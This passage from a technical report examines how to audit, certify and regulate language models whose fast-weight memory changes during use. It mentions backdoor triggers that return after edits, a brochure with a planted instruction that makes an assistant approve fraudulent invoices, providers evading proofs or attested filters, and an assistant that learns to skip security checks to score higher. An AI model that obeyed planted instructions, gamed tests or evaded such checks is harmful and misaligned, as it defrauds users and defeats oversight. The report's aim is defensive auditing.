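Consolidating content into slow weights makes all of these remedies much harder. A reset clears the fast weights, but the content remains in the checkpoint. Returning to an older checkpoint removes it, along with everything else that any user's memory has contributed since.

To remove the input by replay, the operator would have to repeat the consolidation training without it and then rebuild every state that later users wrote with the changed weights. For the 10,000 employees in the earlier example, rebuilding the states would take almost four days of processing for each month of logs, not counting the training.

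Subtraction is exact only if the data enter the weights through sums, as in a Hebbian memory. Ordinary gradient training doesn't work this way, because each step depends on the weights left by all the earlier ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built image classifiers that allow exact subtraction, and their quick deletions matched full retraining in all 2,400 requests, apart from rounding. But when data could be deleted from every weight this way, accuracy on a standard set of small images was only 49%. It reached 98% when they put the deletable layer on top of a frozen pretrained network, whose own training data they could not remove.

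Approximate edits to trained weights can appear to work when they haven't. In the experiment with hidden triggers, Bhattacharjee and colleagues edited either the last layer or a middle layer of each network, using validation data to choose which, and reduced the triggers' success rate to between 1.5 and 7.8%. After a last-layer edit, one training step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images raised the rate back to between 76 and 100%, while a network that had never learned the trigger stayed at 1 to 2%. After a middle-layer edit, the trigger took five steps to return. The edit had blocked the trigger's path to the output, but earlier layers still detected it. The experiment didn't include language models, but an operator who relies on such an edit and then consolidates again would run a similar risk of restoring the removed content.

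Operators have more ways to remove content later if they prepare before they consolidate. They can keep the previous checkpoint and a list of the inputs that went into the new one, and delay consolidation until users have had time to request deletions. They can also train a separate adapter for each customer and leave the shared weights unchanged. To remove something, the operator would discard that customer's adapter and train a new one on the customer's remaining data.

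## Certifying a model whose state keeps changing

Once an auditor has tested a model's memory and the operator has removed whatever failed, customers will want a written statement they can rely on. For a frozen model, the auditor can name the checkpoint and attach the test results. An assistant that writes to its memory all day will have changed before anyone reads the certificate, so the auditor has to decide exactly what to certify. (A certificate here means a technical statement with evidence behind it, not the conformity assessment that a law may require.)

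### Identity, history, size and behaviour

An auditor could certify which model is running, where its state came from, how large the state can get, or how the model behaves. Each claim needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Example | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The service runs the approved checkpoint and update rule | A hash of the checkpoint and software with every response, or a signed report from the hardware | The memory could hold anything |
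| History | Tuesday's state came from the logged inputs | The initial state, a complete log, and a replay or cryptographic proof | The inputs may have included a planted instruction |
| Size | The state's norm never exceeds 100 | A proof from the update rule, or a limit that the software enforces | A small state can still cause harmful answers |
| Behaviour | Fewer than 1% of users' assistants fail the safety suite | Tests on forks of randomly chosen states | Untested requests and later states |

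Suppose an employee's assistant reads a supplier's brochure that contains a hidden instruction to approve the supplier's invoices. The checkpoint hash still matches, because the slow weights haven't changed. Replaying the log, which includes the brochure, reproduces the state exactly. One short instruction hardly affects the state's size. The identity, history and size claims are all true, but the assistant will still approve a fraudulent invoice. A behaviour test would catch this only if it included an invoice from that supplier.

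Passing the behaviour tests doesn't establish the other claims either. A provider could pass them with a smaller model, or with a state that is missing records.

### Hardware attestation

An operator can report a false hash. With hardware attestation, a protected part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, instead hashes the program it loads and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe this approach as fast, but it requires trust in the chip's vendor and in the protected environment itself. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, adds that hardware attestation ties a service to particular graphics chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

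A signed hash of the program and checkpoint supports the identity claim, but it doesn't cover the memory, so an operator could start the approved program from a doctored state. To prevent this, the attested program would have to sign a hash of every state it saves and load only states with a valid signature. The program also needs to be free of security holes. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) warns that an agent able to run arbitrary commands inside the protected environment could bypass the attested program.

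### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that prevents the provider from changing them later. Each answer then comes with a proof that those weights produced it, which anyone can check without rerunning the model.

Such proofs have become much cheaper, though they still cost far more than the computation they cover. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proves all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B for 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, for 6.4 cents. Across tests of this and two other models, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. At the Qwen rate, proving the 20,000 tokens that the office assistant in the earlier examples reads each day would take seven and a half minutes and cost about 31 cents. For 10,000 employees, the operator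 would need 52 chips running all day, which would cost about $3,100.

| System | Largest model or main test | Reported cost | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | The proofs gradually leak the weights |
| FlashProve, from Anthropic | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 9 seconds of chip time per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | It doesn't check random sampling |
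| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds per proof | It checks only a random sample of the computation |

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they reveal some of the model's internal values. Solberg estimates that a provider with secret weights would leak them after about 20,000 proofs, which makes the system suitable for open-weight models and trusted auditors. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers a single token, the most likely one to follow a window of 1,024 tokens. Solberg points out that a provider could cut a reply short without failing the check.

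Both systems also require the provider to serve a version of the model that computes only with whole numbers, which avoids the rounding differences that complicate replay. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely token at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. Weng and colleagues found that merely storing the state at lower precision can make a model lose much of its accuracy, so fast weights could make the conversion to whole numbers harder.

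Song's system avoids the conversion by checking the original computation within a rounding tolerance. It is also the closest fit for a fast-weight model, because the provider commits to each new version of the recurrent state, and the proof for each response links the session's previous state to its new one. However, at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and every response would still pass. Lowering both limits to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by 6.6. Even then, a few altered writes in a long conversation would fall well within the limits.

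Much faster methods exist, but their guarantees are weaker. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports adding about 1% to the running time of a 13-billion-parameter model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a full run of Llama-2-7B in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an older cryptographic system took 388 seconds to prove one. It achieves that speed by replacing standard cryptographic assumptions with an assumption about how separable different models' internal values are.

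The proofs in all these tests cover models without fast-weight layers. If researchers extend them to models with such layers, the main benefit for an auditor would be privacy. A replay requires the user's text, whereas a zero-knowledge proof could show that a state came from a committed log without revealing the log. The proof would not show whether the log was complete.

Consolidation would need a proof of training, which is slower. Xia and colleagues cite a system that takes two to four minutes to prove one fine-tuning step on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. The operator need not prove the training if the auditor checks only its result. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to a finished checkpoint and proves its score on text that the auditor chooses. Proving the operations that the system covers took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter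 model and 512 tokens of text. Committing to the checkpoint takes over two minutes per billion parameters, or roughly half an hour for this model, and the operator would have to repeat it after every consolidation.

### A bound on the state's size

The size claim can rest on mathematics alone. Suppose a memory uses the gated delta rule,

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

with keys of length one, a write strength β between 0 and 1, and a gate α that never exceeds 0.99. Suppose also that each write, the last term, has a norm of at most 1. The norm of a matrix is its raw distance from zero.

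The bracket multiplies old content along the key by 1 − β and leaves the rest unchanged, so it can't increase the norm. The gate then reduces the norm by at least 1%, and the new write adds at most 1:

‖S_t‖ ≤ 0.99 ‖S_{t−1}‖ + 1

If the memory starts at zero, its norm is at most 1 after one write, 1.99 after two and 2.97 after three. These limits approach 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the norm never exceeds 100, whatever the model reads.

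The same reasoning limits how long a write lasts. Each later token multiplies what remains of it by at most 0.99, so at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.66%, is left after 500 tokens. This limit doesn't cover later writes that the original write influenced.

Both results depend heavily on the highest value the gate can take:

| Highest possible gate | Limit on the norm | Most that can remain of a write after 500 tokens |
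|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.66% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 61% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 95% |
| 1 | None | 100% |

These limits are looser than necessary for the delta rule, because each write partly replaces what the memory already holds along its key. If the values have length at most 1, this gives ‖S_t‖² ≤ 0.99² ‖S_{t−1}‖² + 1, which lowers the limit from 100 to about 7.1. Under a rule like Mamba-2's, which decays old content without correcting it, the norm can approach 100 if the same write keeps repeating.

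When the gate can reach 1, no calculation can establish the bound on the state's norm. Take a memory with two-number keys and single-number values, in the state (1, 0). Storing 1 under the key (0, 1) gives (1, 1). Storing 1 under (0.71, −0.71), which is at right angles to that state, then gives (1.71, 0.29). The norm has grown from 1 to 1.41 to 1.73. If a text kept producing keys at right angles to the current state, the norm would reach 100 after 10,000 writes and 1,000 after a million.

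A developer could cap the gate at 0.99, well below its usual value, but a fact from 8,000 tokens ago would then fade to almost nothing. A cap low enough to make the size claim informative therefore rules out the long memory that operators want. The software could instead shrink any state whose norm passes a chosen limit. The size claim would then be true for any gate, but shrinking the state changes the update rule, so evaluators would have to test the altered model.

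### Why a small state can be unsafe

A limit on the norm that allows a state *S* also allows its negative, −*S*, because both have the same norm. If one makes a refusal more likely, the other will usually make it less likely.

A state can also be harmful when its norm is far below the limit. Suppose that, by Young's formula, a write of norm 1, only 1% of the permitted 100, raises the score of "Yes" by 4. That would multiply the odds of "Yes" by 55 and could raise its probability from 5% to 74%.

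A more useful limit would be based on behaviour. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling (2025) look for a connected region of possible weights in which every point provably meets a given specification. Any update that ends inside the region is acceptable, whatever data or training method produced it, and the developer can move any update that ends outside to a point inside. In tests on continual learning and fine-tuning, this prevented forgetting at least as well as methods without guarantees. The same approach could in principle define a safe region for fast weights, but the guarantee would cover only what the specification covers, and nobody has a complete mathematical specification of a safe answer.

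### In-Cell Learning

The most detailed attempt to keep a certified model fixed while it learns concerns slow weights. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from models that developers have released in 4-bit form. These models store each weight as one of 16 codes, with a scale shared by each block of weights. Many slightly different weights round to the same code, so the method writes new knowledge by adjusting weights without changing their codes.

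For example, suppose that the possible values near a weight are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. Anything between 0.35 and 0.5 rounds to 0.4. If the released value is 0.4, the nearer edge is 0.05 away, so training can move the weight by just under 0.05 in either direction without changing its code. In the method's formula, the weight in use is

w = ŵ + M tanh(z)

where ŵ is the released value, *M* is the distance to the nearer edge minus a small margin, and *z* comes from matrices that the training adjusts. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no amount of training can push the weight over the edge. The update is a separate file, and deleting it restores the released model exactly.

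Liu and colleagues tested a sequence of six updates on a published 4-bit version of Qwen3-8B-Base. Each update taught the model 500 new facts, with earlier material mixed in to reduce forgetting. After every second update until the fourth, they consolidated, rounding the current weights into a new 4-bit file. They ran the whole sequence twice:

| Result | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Weights outside their rounding interval, of 6.9 billion, at any of the six checks | 0 | 0 |
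| New facts recalled after the first update | 76.1% | 81.8% |
| New facts recalled after the sixth update | 37.6% | 44.7% |
| Lowest share of its original recall that any earlier batch kept | 94.0% | 92.8% |
| Codes that the two consolidations changed | 33.4% and 34.6% | 34.0% and 34.6% |

The model forgot little but became much worse at learning. At the end of the first run, it recalled about 59% of the facts, averaged over all six batches. The paper says the codes recovered at all six checks were the vendor's, but the first consolidation changed a third of the codes, so the later checks must refer to the new file. An auditor would have to treat each consolidation as a new release.

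The mathematical guarantee also needed a check on the stored numbers. In a first attempt with the 8-billion-parameter model, rounding to 16-bit storage pushed tens of thousands of weights outside their intervals. In two long sequences on a smaller model, one weight out of 1.4 billion fell outside its interval at the sixth update. A bound on a fast-weight state would need the same kind of check.

In the first run, the model kept its codes but lost 3.0 to 4.7 points of accuracy on three standard benchmarks and 13.7 points on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage. With 600 questions per benchmark, the standard error was about 2 points. More than half of the HellaSwag loss came with the first update, when every weight was still within its original interval. A comparison run without the limits moved 29% of the weights outside their intervals and lost 14.5 points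 on HellaSwag, so the limits preserved the codes but made almost no difference to this loss.

In a more extreme case, the update's training had already gone badly wrong. After every weight was moved back inside its interval, the model's codes all still matched the release, but its perplexity was about 2.1 million, which means it could no longer predict text.

Liu and colleagues write that "what is inherited is the reference." The operator can always recover the model that evaluators tested, and can show how far each update moved the model from it. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the release's test results transfer to the updated model, and evaluators still have to test it.

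The method is also designed for deliberate updates. An operator chooses the facts, trains the model on them repeatedly and checks the result. The six updates took about seven hours on one graphics chip. A fast-weight memory, by contrast, changes at every token or chunk, usually without anyone choosing what to store. Liu and colleagues also applied the method to a 27-billion-parameter model with gated linear attention, where all 24 billion constrained weights kept their codes. Those were slow weights, so the check does not show what the model's memory held during a conversation.

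### What NIST's proof covers

On June 9, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a mathematical proof that it says supports moving from one-time security checks to continuous monitoring and updating. The proof addresses a narrower question than how to certify a changing model.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Vassilev considers an infinite set of prompts that a policy forbids and a fixed checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits" is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts *x*, because only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer.

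Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of those prompts. Then a program could try every forbidden prompt with every possible proof until the checker accepts a pair, then output that prompt. The program has to contain *n*, but that takes only about log₂ *n* bits, or 20 bits if *n* is a million. For a large enough *n*, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement for any of those prompts.

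Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any fixed set of guardrails. Experience with jailbreaks makes that very plausible, but this argument alone doesn't prove it. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of a program, and a filter can block a prompt without determining that length. A filter that blocked every prompt couldn't verify the statement either, but it would let no harmful prompt through.

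The proof doesn't deal with changing weights or memory. It also doesn't show that monitoring works, because each updated set of guardrails is still a fixed set with the same limitation. NIST's case for continuous work is mainly economic. It recommends that organisations search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails and prepare to recover quickly, so that finding a new attack costs more than most attackers can afford. This advice is sensible for both frozen models and models with fast weights.

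*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) derives a related limit from the halting problem, the fact that no procedure can predict for every program whether it will ever stop. Auditors can still issue certificates, because a certificate scheme can reject systems it can't assess, even if some of them are safe. Some operators whose systems have safe but complicated memories would then have to simplify those memories or go without a certificate.

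### Drift limits and automatic re-testing

Nobody can prove the behaviour claim for every prompt, so it has to rest on tests, and the auditor needs a rule for when the test results stop being valid. Under the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's drift bounds, for example, the approval would last until a state crossed the limit.

Such a rule is easy to enforce, but a single distance is a poor basis for it. As the earlier comparisons showed, a planted instruction may move a state only slightly, while ordinary use moves it a long way. In the In-Cell Learning experiments, Liu and colleagues looked for a number that operators could use to decide when to consolidate. Within one sequence of updates, the average distance the weights had moved closely tracked the decline in the model's ability to learn, with a correlation of −0.97. Across six sequences with different settings, the rank correlation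 was −0.03. They found no usable threshold, so they consolidated at fixed intervals. They measured learning rather than safety, but a drift limit tuned on one group of users could fail on another in the same way.

A certificate could therefore use several triggers. New tests might start after a distance alarm, after a million tokens, after a software change, or when the operator signs up a new kind of customer. The amount of work depends mostly on the number of false alarms. With a suite of 500 items, the roughly 100 false alarms a night in the earlier example would mean 50,000 test conversations. Where answers are simple enough to compare, labelling only those that differ from the baseline's would reduce the human work.

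The operator also has to decide what users get while a test is running. Leaving the suspicious memory in service defeats the purpose of the test, and turning off writes breaks most of these models. Returning to the last approved snapshot is safer, but the user loses everything the model has stored since then. An attacker who learned how to trigger the alarm could repeatedly erase the recent memory of a competitor's assistant.

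Xie (2026), in *SoftModel*, proposes testing changes before they reach users. The system learns and grows in a working copy, while users get a committed version. The working copy replaces the committed one only if it scores higher on recent data held out of training. Luo and colleagues test each proposed update on a similar principle. An operator of a long-lived memory could run such a test every night and start each morning from the newest state that passed.

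Xie's design protects against careless operators but not dishonest ones. The gate would also need separate safety tests that a good task score can't outweigh, because an assistant that had learned to skip security checks might finish its tasks faster and score higher. Reusing the same held-out questions every night would make the results steadily less reliable.

In *Adaptive Domain Models*, Haynes (2026) describes a procedure for replacing a model's parameters, called warm rotation. Each candidate set of parameters carries the evidence for its approval, and every request runs on one consistent version of the model and its state. This would prevent a service from presenting old test results alongside memory that has since changed. Haynes specifies experiments for the wider design but does not report results.

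### Separating fixed and adaptive parts

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests building models with stable parts that hold safety behaviour and separate parts that learn. Models with fast weights already have a similar division, but the fast weights can still stop the model from using the safety mechanisms in its slow weights.

A stronger separation would put a fixed filter with no memory outside the model to check each answer, or each action such as sending an email, before it took effect. The filter's test results would stay valid when the assistant's memory changed, and hardware attestation could show that the filter ran every time. *Proof-of-Guardrail* describes this kind of arrangement and its main weakness, which is that the filter's code must be public for others to verify it. A malicious developer can therefore study the code and find answers that get past the filter.

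A fixed filter also has limited context for each answer. It might block instructions for making a weapon but let through a payment to a fraudulent supplier, because the payment looks normal unless you know what the employee really wanted. Separation therefore works best for harms that an outsider can recognise from the output alone. For other harms, the operator could require human approval for actions above a certain value. This works regardless of what the memory contains, but it makes the assistant slower to use.

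### Certificates that expire

Continuous certification, another of the Oxford proposals, would replace a single approval with constant monitoring that shows regulators the model's behaviour in real time. Testing on forks keeps the model itself from learning from the tests, but the operator could still train the next checkpoint to pass the known questions, so the auditor needs a supply of new ones.

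Privacy is a harder objection. A regulator with a live view of 10,000 assistants' memories would hold traces of everything 10,000 people had typed. Operators could run the tests themselves and send only the scores, but then the regulator would have to trust them or ask for proof that the tests ran on real states. At current prices, attestation of the testing program would be cheaper than cryptographic proofs.

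Continuous monitoring can cover the four claims at different rates. The identity claim lasts until someone changes the checkpoint or the software, and a hash with each response can confirm it with little computation. The history claim grows with the log, and random replays can test it every day. A size limit derived from the update rule holds until the rule changes. The behaviour claim needs the most frequent renewal, and the certificate should specify which states the auditor tested and when the result expires. For the office assistant, it might read: "On December 1, 300 randomly chosen memories, each less than 30 days old, passed all 500 items. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of such memories would fail. This result expires on December 31, or earlier if the software changes or a new kind of customer joins."

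## What the law asks for and what access auditors need

The office assistant's certificate would be voluntary. But the EU's AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already have rules for systems that change after release, and both let a provider describe changes once, in advance, instead of seeking approval for each one. Neither set of rules mentions fast weights, so applying them to a memory that changes with every token takes some interpretation.

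### EU duties in December 2026

The AI Act's strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the high-risk uses, and AI in products such as medical devices can also qualify. An assistant that drafts emails would not normally be high-risk, but the same software would be if a company used it to rank job applicants.

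Most of these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | In effect since August 2, 2025 |
| Articles 12 (logging), 15 (robustness), 19 and 26 (keeping logs) | Start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for products such as medical devices |
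| Articles 43(4) (planned changes) and 72 (monitoring after sale) | In effect on paper, but with no systems to apply to yet |

How Articles 43(4) and 72 apply is an inference. The Omnibus didn't change their start date, but it delayed Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk.

The delay could last much longer for a product with fast weights. Under the amended Article 111(2), a system already on the market when its deadline arrives stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. A write changes the memory but not the checkpoint or the update rule, so it probably doesn't change the design. If that is right, a company could launch a hiring assistant in November 2027 and let its memory grow for years before any of these duties applied. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2, 2030.

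### Changes planned in advance

After a substantial modification, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether it meets the AI Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. This definition appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act.

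*Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128*, a passage explaining the law's purpose, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes.

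The Act doesn't define "pre-determined", and the provider of a fast-weight model could argue that filing the update rule is enough, because the rule fixes how any given text will change the memory. But the provider doesn't choose the text, and the same rule can store an applicant's name or a preference against graduates of one college. The words "and its performance" suggest that the provider must also show in advance how well the system will work after it has learned. The documentation requirements in the European Union's *Annex IV* (2024) support this reading. They include a description of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant, in a part reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, and signed and dated test reports that cover the planned changes.

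A sufficient description would therefore probably include the update rule, the memory's maximum lifetime, the kinds of history the provider tested, the pass marks, and what happens when a state fails. This list is an inference. Companies already find the Act's definition of a substantial modification hard to apply, and a working group of early adopters calls it vague in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*.

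For a hiring system, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The first outsider to read the provider's description of planned changes might be an official investigating a complaint. Where the Act requires an outside assessor, the Omnibus introduces codes for the technologies each assessor can handle. It lists systems that "learn from their environment" under a heading that excludes generative AI, so an assessor qualified for language models may have no particular expertise in learning systems.

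### A hiring assistant that resets

Suppose that in 2028 a recruitment firm uses a language model with fast weights to rank job applicants, and the software clears the memory after each conversation. The Act doesn't specify whether a write to the fast weights counts as a change to the system. It probably doesn't, because the text is input data and the system returns to its assessed state afterwards. A model's attention cache changes during a conversation in much the same way.

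This reading depends on what the software treats as a conversation. If the firm uploads 200 applications together, the model has already read 199 of them when it reaches the last one. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, but it sets no numerical standard. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. The provider could avoid the problem by resetting the memory after each applicant. Otherwise, it should test whether shuffling the applications changes the ranking.

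The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime, including those that help to identify risks or substantial modifications. The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. Only certain biometric systems have a minimum list. For the hiring assistant, a sensible log would include the checkpoint, the inputs and outputs, and every reset. Failed resets are especially important to record, because the assistant would then start on the next applicant with someone else's application still in its state.

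Whoever controls the logs has to keep them. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives a minimum of six months for providers, unless other law requires something different, and the appliedAI Institute gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system. Most of the record will probably be held by the provider if it hosts the assistant, or by the recruitment firm if the assistant runs on the firm's own servers.

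### A hiring assistant with a memory for each customer

Now suppose the provider keeps a separate set of adaptive weights for each recruitment firm, and these weights accumulate changes from one applicant to the next. This fits the recital's description of learning much better. Each write is then probably a change to the system, but not a substantial modification if it stays within the changes the provider described and assessed. A write outside those limits would be a substantial modification only if it also affected compliance or altered the intended purpose. These conclusions are inferences from the definitions.

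Because the assistant continues to learn, Article 15 would also require the provider to limit the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose the assistant ranks graduates of one college low in March, the firm rejects them, and the memory stores the rejections. In April, the assistant may rank that college's next graduates even lower. An auditor could check for this by giving forks of the March and April states the same set of applications, differing only in the college.

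Ordinary logs may not be enough to investigate such a case. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors can fall short of Article 12 when people and AI work together, because they don't capture failures in delegation and oversight. In this case, such logs would also miss differences between customers' memories. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires documentation of the system's version, but the Act doesn't specify whether each customer's memory counts as a separate version. The log should therefore record which memory state produced each ranking.

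The six-month minimum is also too short for a memory that lasts for years. The Act does require a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, which is a reasonable argument for keeping the inputs as long as the memory they shaped. But data protection law may require the firm to delete rejected applicants' details sooner, and the Act doesn't specify what should then happen to the memory.

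The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to monitor the system's performance and compliance throughout its life, using data that deployers may supply. A provider whose software runs on customers' servers might therefore have to monitor memories it can't see. Article 72 doesn't require customers to hand them over, so the provider would need contracts that give it access. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, is due by September 2, 2027. Ojewale and colleagues propose shared identifiers that would let a model developer, a provider and a customer link their records.

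Balachandran designed the records from DISCERN, the procedure for comparing two models, as evidence for this monitoring. Each record lists the tolerance, the confidence level, the verdict, the number of labels and the results for separate groups. The provider could use DISCERN to compare shortlisting decisions, but people would first have to agree on which decisions were right.

A customer might take over the provider's duties, since Article 25 transfers them to anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system. A customer seems unlikely to take them over just by giving the assistant ordinary applications, because the provider designed the memory to learn from them. Using the same memory to choose which employees to dismiss would be more likely to transfer the duties, because that could change the system's intended purpose. If the duties did transfer, the original provider would normally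 have to give the customer technical documentation and targeted access for testing.

### The FDA's change control plans

Since December 2022, US law has let a medical device maker submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without a new application for each. The device must also be safe and effective without those changes.

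Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, a plan for modifying a device should describe the modifications, give a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol has to cover data, retraining, performance tests and how updates reach users. The plan can include changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ between hospitals.

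A plan could therefore cover an adaptive memory, but describing the update rule alone probably wouldn't be enough. The FDA expects a plan to describe specific modifications that the maker can verify and validate, and a fast-weight memory might change thousands of times while processing one patient's records, too often for anyone to run the protocol before each write.

A more promising approach would be to approve the update rule as part of the device and treat each saved memory as a modification. Suppose a device drafts radiology reports and keeps a memory for each hospital. Every case starts from the last approved memory, and the device adopts a new one only after a nightly test like the one suggested earlier for long-lived memories. The maker would then have one change a day to validate and document, but the device would learn a day late. Whether the FDA would accept this plan is uncertain,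 but it would also help an EU provider argue that it had determined the system's performance in advance.

If the device instead reset its memory after each patient, the maker probably wouldn't need a plan for the writes, but would still have to show in the original application that the device works safely on the longest records it is meant to read.

### What each level of access can establish

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that auditors of a continually learning system need continuous access to its training data, its update dynamics and its current weights. For a memory that resets after each conversation, that is more than an auditor needs. Queries in long conversations, together with a technical check of the reset, would cover most of the new risk. A memory that lasts for months needs much more:

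| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | How the assistant answers from the state the provider supplies | Whether customers' states behave the same way |
| Input logs | What a memory has read, and who supplied it | Whether the log is complete, and how much of the text still affects the answers |
| Snapshots and the ability to fork them | How real adapted states perform on the safety tests | How those states arose, and how they would answer other questions |
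| The checkpoint and update code | What a reset clears and, with logs and snapshots, whether the recorded history produced the state | Whether a correctly reproduced state is safe |
| Live monitoring | Whether the software, states or behaviour have changed since the last test | Whether an unusual change is dangerous, until someone tests it |

If an auditor has only query access, the provider could give it a new account with an almost empty memory. Even with snapshots, the auditor has to be the one who chooses which customers' states to test, because the provider could otherwise offer the 300 best ones. The update code is useful early in an audit, because it shows which counters and buffers a complete snapshot must include.

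The AI Act gives its strongest access powers to public authorities. Under the Omnibus, the European Commission's AI Office supervises most assistants whose provider also developed the underlying model. National authorities supervise most others. The AI Office can demand access to a system, order a company to retain data, and appoint independent auditors. The Omnibus doesn't mention memory snapshots, but these powers seem broad enough to cover them. An auditor who isn't working for an authority will usually have to negotiate access by contract.

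Providers have good reason to withhold the checkpoint and update code if these are trade secrets, but that objection is weak for an open-weight model whose code is already public. For a closed model, the auditor can choose the states and tests, run them on the provider's machines, and take away only the results. When a company builds a high-risk product on someone else's model, Article 25 of the Act will require the company and the supplier to agree in writing on the technical access the company needs to comply. The exemption for free and open-source tools doesn't cover general-purpose models.

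Privacy is a stronger objection, because a customer's log and memory can contain information about people who never agreed to an audit. The auditor could instead invent customers, give each one several months of realistic history, and test the resulting states. This would reveal many general faults without exposing anyone's data. It would not show whether a real customer's memory contains a planted instruction, so the auditor would still need the real state to investigate a suspected attack.

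The cost depends mainly on how much the provider stores and how many answers people have to check. For 10,000 users of the example office assistant, six months of input logs would take up about 144 GB, and nightly snapshots would take up about 34 TB. Testing 300 states on 500 items each would produce 150,000 answers and, at 400 tokens per item, process 60 million tokens. The processing would cost about $300 at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, and paying people to judge the answers would cost far more.
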